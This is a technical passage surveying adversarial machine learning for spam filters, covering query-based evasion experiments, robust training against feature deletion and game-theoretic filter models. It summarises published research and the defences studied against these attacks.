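Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this algorithm on two spam filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy model, trained with 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. Like naive Bayes, the maximum entropy model adds up weights, but it chooses them to predict the labels directly. They set both thresholds so that each filter flagged 10% of legitimate test mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to inconsistent labelling.

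The simulated spammer didn't know the full set of features and could change only words from a list. One list had 23,000 dictionary words, another had the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and a third had 1,000 random English words. Every change counted equally. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, and compared the number of changes it made with the fewest needed to get the spam past the filter, which they computed from the filter's weights.

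| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the optimum | Median queries | Most queries in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
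| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every setting, the median disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum. The worst needed 50% more, within the proven limit of 100%. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more features with large weights, so the spammer needed fewer changes and had fewer to consider removing. Using a short word list cut the number of queries by about 90% and made the disguise only slightly longer.

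These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer couldn't find a single feature that flipped the decision, which were 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. At this stage the spammer could change any word in the body of the message, but not the subject line or other features, which sometimes outweighed everything in the body. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could get round this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages, but they didn't test either remedy.

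### What the queries would cost a spammer

At the bulk-mail price Graham quoted, sending 261,000 messages would cost about $23. The real cost would be higher, because the spammer also has to set up test accounts and check what happened to each message. In their companion paper on good-word attacks, Lowd and Meek judged 100,000 queries a reasonable number for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By that standard, most of the attacks in the Hotmail experiment were practical against a large webmail service but not against a small organisation with its own filter.

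In the companion paper, Lowd and Meek also looked for lists of innocent words that would work on many messages, so that a spammer could use one set of queries for a whole campaign. They compared three ways of building such a list on the same Hotmail data.

The first method needs no queries. The spammer picks words that are common in public collections of ordinary English, such as news articles, but rare in spam. The second method starts by finding two messages that differ by a single word, one flagged and one accepted. The spammer adds dictionary words to the flagged message, one at a time, and keeps each word that gets it accepted. The third method also ranks these words by strength. The spammer adds a suspicious word to the same flagged message and checks which of the innocent words still get it accepted. Those words must outweigh the suspicious one.

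| Method | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

"Words needed" is the number of added words that would get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter. The first few thousand queries helped most, particularly against the maximum entropy filter. Ranking the words took about 60,000 more queries and reduced the number needed by only 30 against naive Bayes and 11 against maximum entropy. If the reader never sees the extra words, adding them has almost no downside for the spammer, and the list that takes no queries may be good enough.

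Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, adding the list of first good words to spam reduced the amount blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maximum entropy. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam contained the added words, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. Retraining worked equally well against the list of strongest words. The experiment covered only one round, so the spammer never looked for new words. In practice, the outcome depends on whether the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can build a new list.

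### Classifiers with one convex side

Lowd and Meek's guarantees covered linear classifiers and a few simple logical rules. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended them to any classifier on continuous features whose flagged or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex. A detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour has a ball-shaped accepted region, which is convex, but its flagged region is not.

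If the flagged region is convex and costs are linear, the attacker doesn't need to measure any weights. To test a cost C, the attacker changes one feature at a time by the amount that costs C, trying both an increase and a decrease. With D features, this takes at most 2D queries. Every change costing C or less is a weighted average of these single-feature changes. If the filter flags all the single-feature changes, convexity means that it must also flag every average of them, so no disguise costing C or less can work. If the filter accepts one, the attacker has found a disguise that costs C. Either result gives the attacker a new limit on the minimum cost, and the attacker can repeat the test with a value of C between the lower and upper limits.

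In the earlier example with three features, a budget of 1 can lower the score by 1 point using feature 1, 2 points using feature 2, or 0.5 points using feature 3. None of these closes the gap of 4, so the attacker needs a budget above 1. A budget of 4 is enough, since it lowers the score by 4 points using feature 1 or 8 using feature 2. The search then tries the geometric mean of these two budgets, which is 2. At that budget, feature 2 just closes the gap and the others fall short. The attacker reaches the same answer as before without working out how the features compare in weight.

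The method needs few queries even when there are many features. Suppose there are 100 features and the attacker knows only that the minimum cost lies between 1 and 1,024. Seven rounds of at most 200 queries each, or at most 1,400 in total, are enough to find it to within 10%. Nelson and colleagues also gave a version that needs fewer queries when high precision is required, and showed that no method could improve on it by much in the worst case.

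A convex accepted region is harder to search because the accepted input closest to the ideal one may differ from it in several features at once. If the accepted region is a small disc up and to the right of the ideal input, changing either feature alone will always miss it. The attacker instead takes a random walk inside the accepted region, starting from the known accepted input and using queries to stay inside. The attacker uses the points visited to estimate the region's centre, cuts the region through it, discards the side farther from the ideal input, and repeats the process on the rest. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. The number of queries grows roughly as D^5, where D is the number of features. This is polynomial but suggests about ten billion queries for 100 features, which is too many to be of much practical use to spammers.

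The way costs add up matters as much as the shape of the region. The longer paper *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), also considers an attacker whose cost is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the ideal input. All inputs at a given cost then lie on a sphere, which has no corners to test. However many points on the sphere the filter flags, the accepted region could still reach in between them. When the flagged region is convex, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least

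[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

where 1 + ε is the allowed ratio between the attacker's cost and the minimum. With 100 features, finding a disguise within twice the minimum cost can take more than a million queries, and getting within 10% can take more than 10^37.

Those numbers offer a defender limited reassurance, because they apply to the hardest convex regions and to attackers who insist on a nearly optimal disguise. An attacker facing a linear classifier can measure its weights and then minimise whatever cost applies. With 100 features, even the simple single-feature search gets within about ten times the minimum Euclidean cost, which may be good enough for a spammer.

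### Why evasion can be easier than reconstruction

An attacker who had mapped a classifier's whole boundary could work out the smallest change needed to evade it without any more queries. This approach is sensible for linear classifiers, and Lowd and Meek's algorithm for continuous features uses it, but it takes far too many queries for convex regions in general. Goyal and Rademacher (2009) proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* that the number of queries needed to approximate an unknown convex region can grow exponentially with the square root of the number of features, even if the learner also receives random points from inside the region.

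The basic shape in their proof shows why an attacker can avoid this work. It is a many-sided diamond, the higher-dimensional version of an octahedron, with a low pyramid on some of its faces. With 30 features, the diamond has 60 corners and over a billion faces. A query at one face shows nothing about whether the others have pyramids, so mapping the shape exactly would mean checking all of them. (The full proof combines many such shapes, because the pyramids on a single diamond take up too little of its volume to matter in an approximation.)

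Suppose that this shape is the flagged region, the attacker's ideal input is at its centre, and changes to every feature count equally. The smallest change that escapes the region moves the input just past one of the corners, where no pyramid blocks it. The attacker can find this change by searching along 60 directions, without knowing which faces have pyramids.

These results assume that the attacker can query any combination of feature values and always gets a clear answer. But a spammer has to write an email that produces the chosen values, and may not know exactly which features the filter measures. The convex methods also need continuous features, so they don't apply directly to a filter that only checks whether words are present. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues named Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two result as the only one known outside the convex family. They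 also pointed out that a large number of queries looks suspicious. Attackers respond by spreading their queries over several accounts or sending them slowly.

All of the guarantees also assume a fixed classifier. Nelson and colleagues left open what happens when a filter retrains on the attacker's queries. Labelling every query as spam could block the search, but many queries will resemble legitimate mail, so they would then work as a poisoning attack.

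## Training against the worst deletion of features

With enough queries, an attacker can find the few features that a filter relies on most. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) sought to train classifiers that depend less heavily on a few features. They considered changes in spam, where a word like "hurricane" may be a good indicator for a while and then disappear, as well as ordinary failures, such as a digital camera losing some of its pixels. Their method assumes that an adversary will delete up to K features from every input, choosing the deletions that hurt the classifier most, so it doesn't need to predict which features will go missing.

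### The minimax objective

Globerson and Roweis started from the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Each feature then contributes y × weight × value to a message's margin, and a positive contribution pushes the classifier towards the right answer. The classifier is correct whenever the margin is above zero, but SVM training asks for a margin of at least 1 and penalises any shortfall:

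hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

An SVM also penalises large weights, to stop the classifier from fitting accidents in the training data. This is regularisation. Globerson and Roweis kept the penalty but replaced each message's hinge loss with the worst value that the adversary could cause:

minimise, over the weights w: ½‖w‖² + C × the sum, over the training messages, of the highest hinge loss after deleting up to K features

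Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and C sets the balance between the two terms. Deleting a feature sets its value to zero, as if the word were not in the message. The adversary can delete different features from different messages, and it attacks legitimate mail as well as spam.

The margin is a sum, so deleting a feature removes only that feature's contribution. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest positive contributions. For example, if a message has four features that contribute 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, and K is 2, the worst deletion removes the features that contribute 1.2 and 0.9.

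| K | Contributions deleted | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

At K = 2 the classifier still classifies the message correctly, but only narrowly, and the training loss is 0.9. The adversary never deletes the fourth feature, because that feature already counts against the correct answer. Each deletion uses one unit of K, so ranking the features by their contributions is enough to find the worst deletion, whereas the 2004 model requires solving a knapsack problem.

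### Turning two problems into one

The learner still has to minimise a quantity that contains a maximisation, and the K largest contributions change whenever the weights do. Globerson and Roweis removed the inner maximisation with linear programming duality, which replaces a maximum with an equal minimum:

total of the K largest contributions = the minimum, over z, of K × z + the sum, over the features, of max(0, contribution − z)

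Each deleted contribution is at most z plus any excess over z, so the right-hand side is never less than the total deleted. It equals that total when z lies between the last contribution deleted and the first one kept. In the example with K = 2, the two largest contributions total 2.1. Setting z to 0.5 gives 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1, while a z of 1 gives 2.2 and a z of 0.2 gives 2.3.

The learner can now choose the weights and a value of z for each message in a single minimisation. This is a convex quadratic programme, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it in polynomial time. However, it is much larger than the ordinary SVM problem because it needs a variable for every feature of every training message.

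Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every input, as a broken sensor would. This assumption is less pessimistic, but the worst case is harder to compute. The shortcut fails because a single set of deletions now affects all the inputs, so the learner may have to try every set. With 57 features and K = 10, there are about 43 billion sets.

### Why the weight spreads out

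Suppose one classifier gets a margin of 2 from a single word, and another gets the same margin from ten words that contribute 0.2 each. Ordinary hinge loss is zero for both. If the adversary can delete one word, the first margin drops to 0 and the second to 1.8, so only the first classifier has a positive loss.

An ordinary SVM also spreads weight across features to some extent, because squaring the weights penalizes one large weight more than several small ones. But if one feature is much more reliable than the rest, the SVM will still rely heavily on it. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, tested an extreme case. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features, flipped each label with a probability of 20%, and then added two more features that were both copies of the resulting label. An SVM made no errors on test data with one copy missing.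 With both missing, its error rate rose to 47.7%, barely better than chance, because it had put essentially all its weight on the two copies. Dekel and Shamir's own method, which also trains against the worst deletions, had an error rate of 22%, close to the best possible. They had specified in advance that the two extra features were ten times as valuable as the others, so the test shows how the method can perform with good information about which features are at risk.

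### The experiments

Globerson and Roweis tested their robust classifier on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. They chose 12 pairs of digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, trained on only 50 images of each digit, and deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. They repeated this with 20 random selections of images. Error rates rose with the number of deleted pixels, but more slowly for the robust classifier than for the SVM.

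The best value of K was smaller than the number of pixels deleted. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, it was about 25. This is because the experiment deleted pixels at random, which does less harm than deleting the same number of well-chosen ones. Globerson and Roweis found that deleting the pixels the simulated adversary would have removed turned a 5 into something like a 3, and a 9 into something like a 7.

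The robust classifier and the SVM were also trained on 50 emails from Spambase and tested on 300 others. The robust classifier beat the SVM even with no words deleted. On a second collection, drawn from one author's mailbox, it beat the SVM with up to 20 of the 185 features deleted. With more deleted, neither classifier did better than giving every message the more common label.

A chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test. The researchers trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 emails from three others. With a vocabulary of 206,908 words, the quadratic programme would have needed more than 800 million variables, so they used an iterative method instead. It finds the worst deletions for the current weights, adjusts the weights, and repeats, for a few hundred rounds at most. The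 SVM classified 77.20% of the test emails correctly, and the robust classifier with K = 14 classified 86.63% correctly, making about two-fifths fewer errors.

That is a large gain, but nobody had deleted anything from the test emails. The result shows that the method works well despite differences between people's mail, which are closer to drift than to evasion. Dekel and Shamir came nearer to a real attack by removing the most valuable features from each test input. Their methods made far fewer errors than an SVM on both Spambase and MNIST, but they didn't include Globerson and Roweis's classifier in that comparison. They did compare their approach with that classifier under random deletion, and theirs had the lower error rate.

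### Other limits on the adversary

Deleting K features is one example of a perturbation budget, a fixed limit on how far an input may be changed. Changes within the limit carry no penalty. Several other versions appeared in the same period, most of them intended for noisy or missing measurements. Later work on neural networks relies heavily on such budgets.

El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis proposed an interval model in 2003, in which each feature may lie anywhere within a stated range. If feature j can move by up to r_j in either direction, the worst case lowers the margin by the sum of r_j × |w_j|. The model allows every feature to take its worst value at once, which is often implausible for measurement errors.

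An ellipsoid around each input rules out such extreme combinations and can also reflect the fact that some measurements vary together. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, showed that the worst point in the ellipsoid has a margin of

margin at the centre − γ × √(wᵀΣw)

where the matrix Σ gives the ellipsoid's shape and γ its size. The training problem is again convex. *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers* applies the same idea to molecular data, with a separate ellipsoid for each data point.

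The ellipsoid also has a probabilistic meaning. Suppose the designer knows only the mean and covariance of a noisy input and wants its margin to reach the target with a probability of at least 90%. A γ of 3 is enough for any distribution with that mean and covariance, and 1.28 is enough if the noise follows a normal distribution. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) had earlier applied this kind of worst case to whole classes, minimising the highest possible probability of error over all distributions in which each class had a given mean and covariance.

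Dekel and Shamir gave each feature a value and let the adversary remove any set of features whose total value stayed within a limit. They replaced the squared penalty on weights with a cap on each weight's size, which forces the classifier to use many features. With a large enough safety margin, the same method handles features that the adversary replaces with random noise, such as blood test results from a contaminated sample.

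Teo, Globerson and colleagues put many of these models into a single framework in *Convex Learning with Invariances*. The designer lists the changes that should not affect the answer, such as rotating a digit slightly or writing "V1agra" for "Viagra". Training remains convex for any such list, and it is practical as long as a program can quickly find the worst change for a given input. The changes must be limited, because rotating a 6 too far makes it a 9, and one substitution and one insertion turn "Viagra" into "diagram".

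For spam, Teo and colleagues let the adversary multiply the counts of up to ten words by factors from 0.5 to 8. Training against these changes raised accuracy to 83.71%, compared with 81.73% for training against deletion and 74.75% for ordinary hinge loss. The emails were the same as in the *Dataset Shift* chapter, but the preprocessing was different.

### When worst-case training is ordinary regularisation

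All these methods look like additions to the SVM, but the ordinary SVM already solves a worst-case problem of its own. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who can move the training points but has one budget, c, for the total distance moved. They proved that, whatever the weights,

highest total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c × ‖w‖

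provided that no linear classifier gets every training point right. The right-hand side is what a regularised SVM minimises. (The usual version squares ‖w‖, which is equivalent after a change in the balance between the two terms.)

To see why, suppose a classifier has weights of 3 and 4, so that ‖w‖ is 5, and the adversary has a budget c of 0.2. Moving a point by 0.2 in the most damaging direction lowers its margin by 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the classifier already gets that point wrong, the point's hinge loss rises by 1. Splitting the budget among several points can't do more damage, and does less if some of them have margins above 1. The adversary's best attack therefore adds c × ‖w‖ to the loss.

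The penalty depends on how the adversary measures distance. If distance is the largest change to any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. If it is the sum of the changes to all features, the penalty depends only on the largest absolute weight, which Dekel and Shamir capped.

Earlier researchers had missed this connection. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) points out that most robust models, including Globerson and Roweis's, had started from an SVM that was already regularised. Xu and colleagues used the result to explain why regularised classifiers do well on new data, which they treated as a disturbed copy of the training data.

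The equivalence depends on the shared budget. If each of 1,000 messages had its own budget of 0.2, the total movement could reach 200, and the matching penalty could be up to 1,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues considered this far too cautious, since random errors rarely all push in the most harmful direction. But spammers who find a good disguise use it on every message, so separate budgets describe evasion better. This helps explain why the SVMs in Dekel and Shamir's tests did badly despite regularisation.

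### Preparing for an adversary who doesn't exist

Real spammers don't try to maximise a filter's loss, since they gain nothing from blocked legitimate mail and need their own messages to sell something. With K = 2, the worst-case adversary would cut "valuable investment promotion" to "valuable", which gets past Graham's filter but leaves no sales pitch. A filter trained against such attacks may be less accurate on ordinary mail because it was trained to stop messages that nobody would send.

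The *Dataset Shift* chapter acknowledges that its adversary may be stronger than a real spammer, who may not know the details of the filter. It argues that a classifier trained for the worst case is robust to any strategy, so the designer needs no model of how the adversary chooses which features to delete. This is an advantage over the 2004 filter, which could accept undisguised spam because it was designed on the assumption that spam would be disguised. Under the minimax objective, a spammer who deletes the wrong words, or none, causes no more loss on a training message than the designer has already allowed for.

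The designer still needs a model of what the adversary can do. The guarantee covers deletions, but the most damaging attack in the 2004 tests added words. Teo and colleagues' scaling model covers only part of this gap, because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero, so the adversary in the model can't add a word that the message doesn't already contain.

Choosing K is also difficult. If it is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover the attack, and if it is too large, accuracy suffers unnecessarily. The chapter recommends picking the value that works best on separate validation data, including zero if deletions don't matter. In the digit experiments, the validation images had lost as many pixels as the test images, so the researchers could tune K to the number of deletions in the test, whereas a spam filter's designer has only past mail to tune it on. With a game that gives the spammer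 a separate payoff, the designer can avoid defending against attacks that wouldn't benefit the spammer, but must estimate what the spammer wants.

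## Prediction games: moving at the same time or in turn

In worst-case training, every loss to the filter counts as a gain to the sender. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, gave each side its own objective and asked which filter to train when both sides choose at the same time. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the designer choose first and the sender respond. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, corrected an error in the 2009 theory and ran larger tests.

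In their example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites.

### Two sets of costs

Both games start from n old messages. Message i has features x_i and a class y_i, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The designer chooses the weights w of a linear filter, which flags a message when its score, w·x, is above zero. The sender replaces each x_i with a new version x_i′. The altered messages are a forecast of future mail, and the designer trains on them. Each player wants the lowest possible cost:

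designer's cost = the sum, over the messages, of c_i × loss(w·x_i′, y_i) + (ρ_d / 2) × ‖w‖²

sender's cost = the sum, over the messages, of s_i × loss(w·x_i′) + (ρ_s / 2) × the average of ‖x_i′ − x_i‖²

The factors c_i and s_i are the weights that determine how much each message matters to each player. In the experiments, every message had the same weight, 1/n. The last term in the designer's cost is ordinary regularisation. The last term in the sender's cost is the manipulation cost, which grows with the squared distance between the old and new versions of a message, so doubling the distance quadruples the cost. Unlike a perturbation budget, this term allows changes of any size and penalises all of them.

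A single player stands for all senders, honest and abusive. A newsletter publisher, like a spammer, loses when a filter flags the message, so the sender's loss rises with the score whatever the message's true class. Both players want legitimate mail to score low, so their interests conflict only over spam. The model leaves out competition among spammers and describes them all with a single parameter, ρ_s.

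### Choosing at the same time

In the simultaneous version, which the authors call static, the best filter depends on the disguise and the best disguise depends on the filter. Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is reasonable only under four conditions:

1. Both players act without seeing the other's choice.
2. Both know the two cost functions and all the choices open to each side.
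3. Both minimise their own cost.
4. The game has exactly one equilibrium.

The fourth condition matters because a filter from one equilibrium can do arbitrarily badly against a disguise from another. Similarly, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

The first condition fails whenever a spammer can test messages against the filter, as in Lowd and Meek's attacks. Brückner and colleagues suggest treating the contest as a series of simultaneous games if the designer can instead retrain the filter on the messages that arrive.

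Some games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on one choice. Suppose a filter can watch for only one of two words, and a spammer must use one of them. The filter's designer wants to pick the same word as the spammer, who wants to pick a different one, so one of them always has a reason to switch. Brückner and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring smooth, convex losses and penalties that curve upwards everywhere. They also require each player's choices to form a bounded, convex set that includes its edges. Each player then has a single best response that changes gradually as the other's choice changes, so a standard theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium.

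Real emails don't meet the last of these requirements, because a word is either present or absent. Allowing values in between gives the simulated sender too much freedom. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than it should be, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

To guarantee that there is only one equilibrium, they add three requirements:

- The two players' loss functions have the same curvature at every score.
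- The product of ρ_d and ρ_s is large enough. The cheaper it is to alter messages, the more heavily the designer must penalise large weights.
- Either both players give each message the same importance, or the cost of altering one message doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Squared distance satisfies the second option.

### The error in the 2009 proof

The 2009 paper had claimed a unique equilibrium, but Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at Würzburg, found a flaw in the proof. The proof uses a matrix J that records how each player's marginal costs respond to small changes in both players' choices. If J is positive definite, meaning that v·Jv is positive for every non-zero vector v, the equilibrium is unique. The proof split J into two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded from this that J was positive definite.

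That step is invalid because two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can have a sum with a negative one. For example, let A have rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (10, 1). All the eigenvalues of both are 1, but A + B has rows (2, 10) and (10, 2), and its eigenvalues are 12 and −8. Positive eigenvalues also don't guarantee that a matrix is positive definite unless it is symmetric, and J generally is not. With v = (1, −1), vᵀAv = 1 − 10 + 1 = −8.

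The 2012 proof uses definiteness directly. It splits J into three parts and shows, under the requirements listed above, that one part is positive definite and that v·Mv is never negative when M is either of the other two. Their sum, J, is therefore positive definite, and the conclusion follows. The error affected the guarantee of uniqueness, not the measured accuracy of the 2009 filters.

### Nash logistic regression

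The main example uses the logistic loss, which is similar to the hinge loss but smooth. The designer's loss for a message is log(1 + e^(−y × score)), and the sender's is log(1 + e^score). The two losses have equal curvature at every score. With equal weights on all messages, the game has a unique equilibrium whenever ρ_d × ρ_s is at least 1. If ρ_s is 8, for instance, any ρ_d of at least 0.125 satisfies this condition.

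One way to find the equilibrium is to compute each player's best response to the other's current choice, move both players part of the way towards those responses, and repeat until neither can do better by switching. Each round requires solving several optimisation problems. On one collection of emails, the method took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier. A second algorithm replaces these problems with simple gradient steps but often needs several thousand of them.

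Brückner and colleagues started both algorithms from random points to test whether they reached the same equilibrium. They always did when the condition on ρ_d × ρ_s held, and also when the product was as little as a quarter of the required value. When it was smaller still, some runs failed to converge or began to move toward different equilibria. The condition is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary, but dropping it altogether is risky.

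Neither player in these games makes random choices. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, extended the static game so that the designer picks a filter at random from one probability distribution and the attacker picks a disguise at random from another. They report that in tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, their classifiers balanced detection and false alarms better than earlier secure classifiers did, including against attacks that differed from the ones in the model.

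### Committing to a filter first

A designer who releases a filter for anyone to inspect has to assume that the sender will respond to it. The designer's problem is then:

choose w to minimise the designer's cost, given that the messages x_i′ minimise the sender's cost for that w

This is a bilevel problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. The sender's best disguise depends on the filter, so the designer must solve the sender's problem again for every candidate filter w. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when all the costs and constraints are linear. If the sender has several equally good responses, the designer prepares for the most harmful one.

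Brückner and Scheffer found a way to remove the inner problem. A movement of x in a direction at right angles to w has a cost but leaves the score unchanged, so the sender never makes one. The best response therefore moves the message along the weight vector:

x_i′ = x_i + τ_i × w

Setting the derivative of the sender's cost to zero gives the distance:

τ_i = −(n × s_i / ρ_s) × the slope of the sender's loss at the new score

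Since w·w = ‖w‖², the new score is the old score plus τ_i × ‖w‖². A response that could have involved hundreds of thousands of features reduces to one number per message, τ_i, and one equation determines it. The designer can now choose w and all the τ_i in a single optimization problem. That problem is generally not convex, so a standard solver finds a local optimum and may miss a better one.

The shortcut requires the sender's loss to be convex and every point in the feature space to correspond to some message. The second assumption is doubtful for text, because the formula may call for adding a third of an occurrence of the word "syntax" or removing a word that the message never contained.

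### A sender with a linear loss

The simplest case is a sender whose loss is the score itself. The slope is then 1 everywhere, and with equal weights τ_i is −1/ρ_s for every message. Each score falls by the same amount:

κ = ‖w‖² / ρ_s

A filter with weights of 3 and 4 has a ‖w‖² of 25. If ρ_s is 50, every score falls by 0.5.

Suppose the designer uses the hinge loss. An ordinary SVM penalizes spam that scores below 1 and legitimate mail that scores above −1. To avoid a penalty after a drop of 0.5, spam has to start at 1.5 or more, and legitimate mail can start as high as −0.5. For a drop of κ, the margin is 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for legitimate mail. This is an SVM with uneven margins, a method that already existed for classifying documents and doesn't model an adversary. As alterations become harder to make, κ shrinks to zero and the method becomes an ordinary SVM.

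The margins are uneven because the designer expects spam to change, but under the linear loss the designer also expects legitimate senders to lower their scores just as much. If those senders change nothing, the filter will make mistakes the designer didn't foresee. For example, with κ at 0.5, the designer expects a legitimate message that now scores 0.3 to arrive at −0.2, but if it arrives unchanged, the filter flags it.

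A logistic loss for the sender mostly avoids this. Its slope is close to 1 for high scores and close to 0 for low ones, so a sender whose message already scores well below zero has little reason to alter it. The table shows the predicted scores when ‖w‖² / ρ_s is 1.

| Score before | Score after, linear loss | Score after, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| −3 | −4.00 | −3.05 |

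The linear case also shows what changes when the designer moves first. Suppose a spam message scores 1 before disguise and disguise lowers the score by κ = 0.2, leaving 0.8. Doubling every weight doubles the original score to 2 but quadruples κ to 0.8, leaving 1.2. Doubling the weights again leaves 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, the same as at the start. In the simultaneous game, the designer treats the disguised message as fixed, so the first doubling seems to raise its score from 0.8 to 1.6. In both games the sender's disguise is the best response to the chosen filter, but only a designer who moves first considers how that response would change with a different filter.

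### Tests on mail from later years

Brückner and Scheffer tested three leader models in 2011 on four collections of email, each sorted by date:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email service provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
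| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

They set aside the oldest 4,000 emails in each collection for training. From these they drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, trained every method on them, and repeated this 20 times with different draws. They divided each collection's remaining emails into 20 blocks in date order, which gave 80 blocks across the four collections. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, the harmonic mean of the proportion of flagged mail that is spam and the proportion of spam that the filter flags.

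On each block they compared every pair of methods with a statistical test at the 5% level and counted a significant difference as a win for the better method. In the table, 69:6 means 69 wins and 6 losses, with no significant difference on the other 5 blocks.

| Opponent | Leader model with logistic loss | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69:6 | 72:0 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57:5 | 72:0 |
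| Teo and colleagues' SVM, trained against rescaled features | 30:18 | 40:6 |
| Leader model with worst-case loss | 48:9 | 57:2 |
| Leader model with linear loss | 23:10 | 33:17 |
| Each other | 16:14 | 14:16 |

Both game models clearly beat the ordinary classifiers. The leader model with a worst-case loss, in which the sender's only aim is to maximise the filter's loss, did much worse than the other game models. This supports the argument for giving the sender separate interests.

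The table gives little reason to prefer one order of moves. The logistic leader model narrowly beat Nash logistic regression when the two met, but Nash logistic regression had the better record against every other opponent. The counts are also less precise than they look because the 80 trials are not independent. The 20 versions of each filter learned from samples of the same 4,000 emails, and blocks from one collection resemble each other.

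On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well, with three of the game models slightly ahead. Brückner and Scheffer attribute the similar results to the short period covered, since mail hardly changes within three months. On the other three collections, which cover several years, the game models did better than the ordinary classifiers.

They also checked which edits the leader model predicts senders will make. With ρ_s at 4, the simulated sender added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to each legitimate message and deleted 1.6. With ρ_s at 64, the figures for spam fell to 7.1 and 8.7, and those for legitimate messages didn't change. The two classes had equal weights and equal penalties on edits, so the difference between them comes from the shape of the logistic loss. This agrees with the belief that most legitimate senders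 don't write with filters in mind, although the experiment didn't measure what real senders did.

### What the 2012 study added

Brückner and colleagues used the same four collections but left out the leader models. They added a Nash version of the SVM, with a smoothed loss, and compared both Nash models with an SVM like Globerson and Roweis's, trained to allow for the deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message.

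| Method | Against ordinary SVM | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against the deletion-trained SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57:8 | 59:5 | 57:5 |
| Nash SVM | 65:2 | 71:2 | 57:3 |
| Deletion-trained SVM | 20:30 | 29:19 | – |

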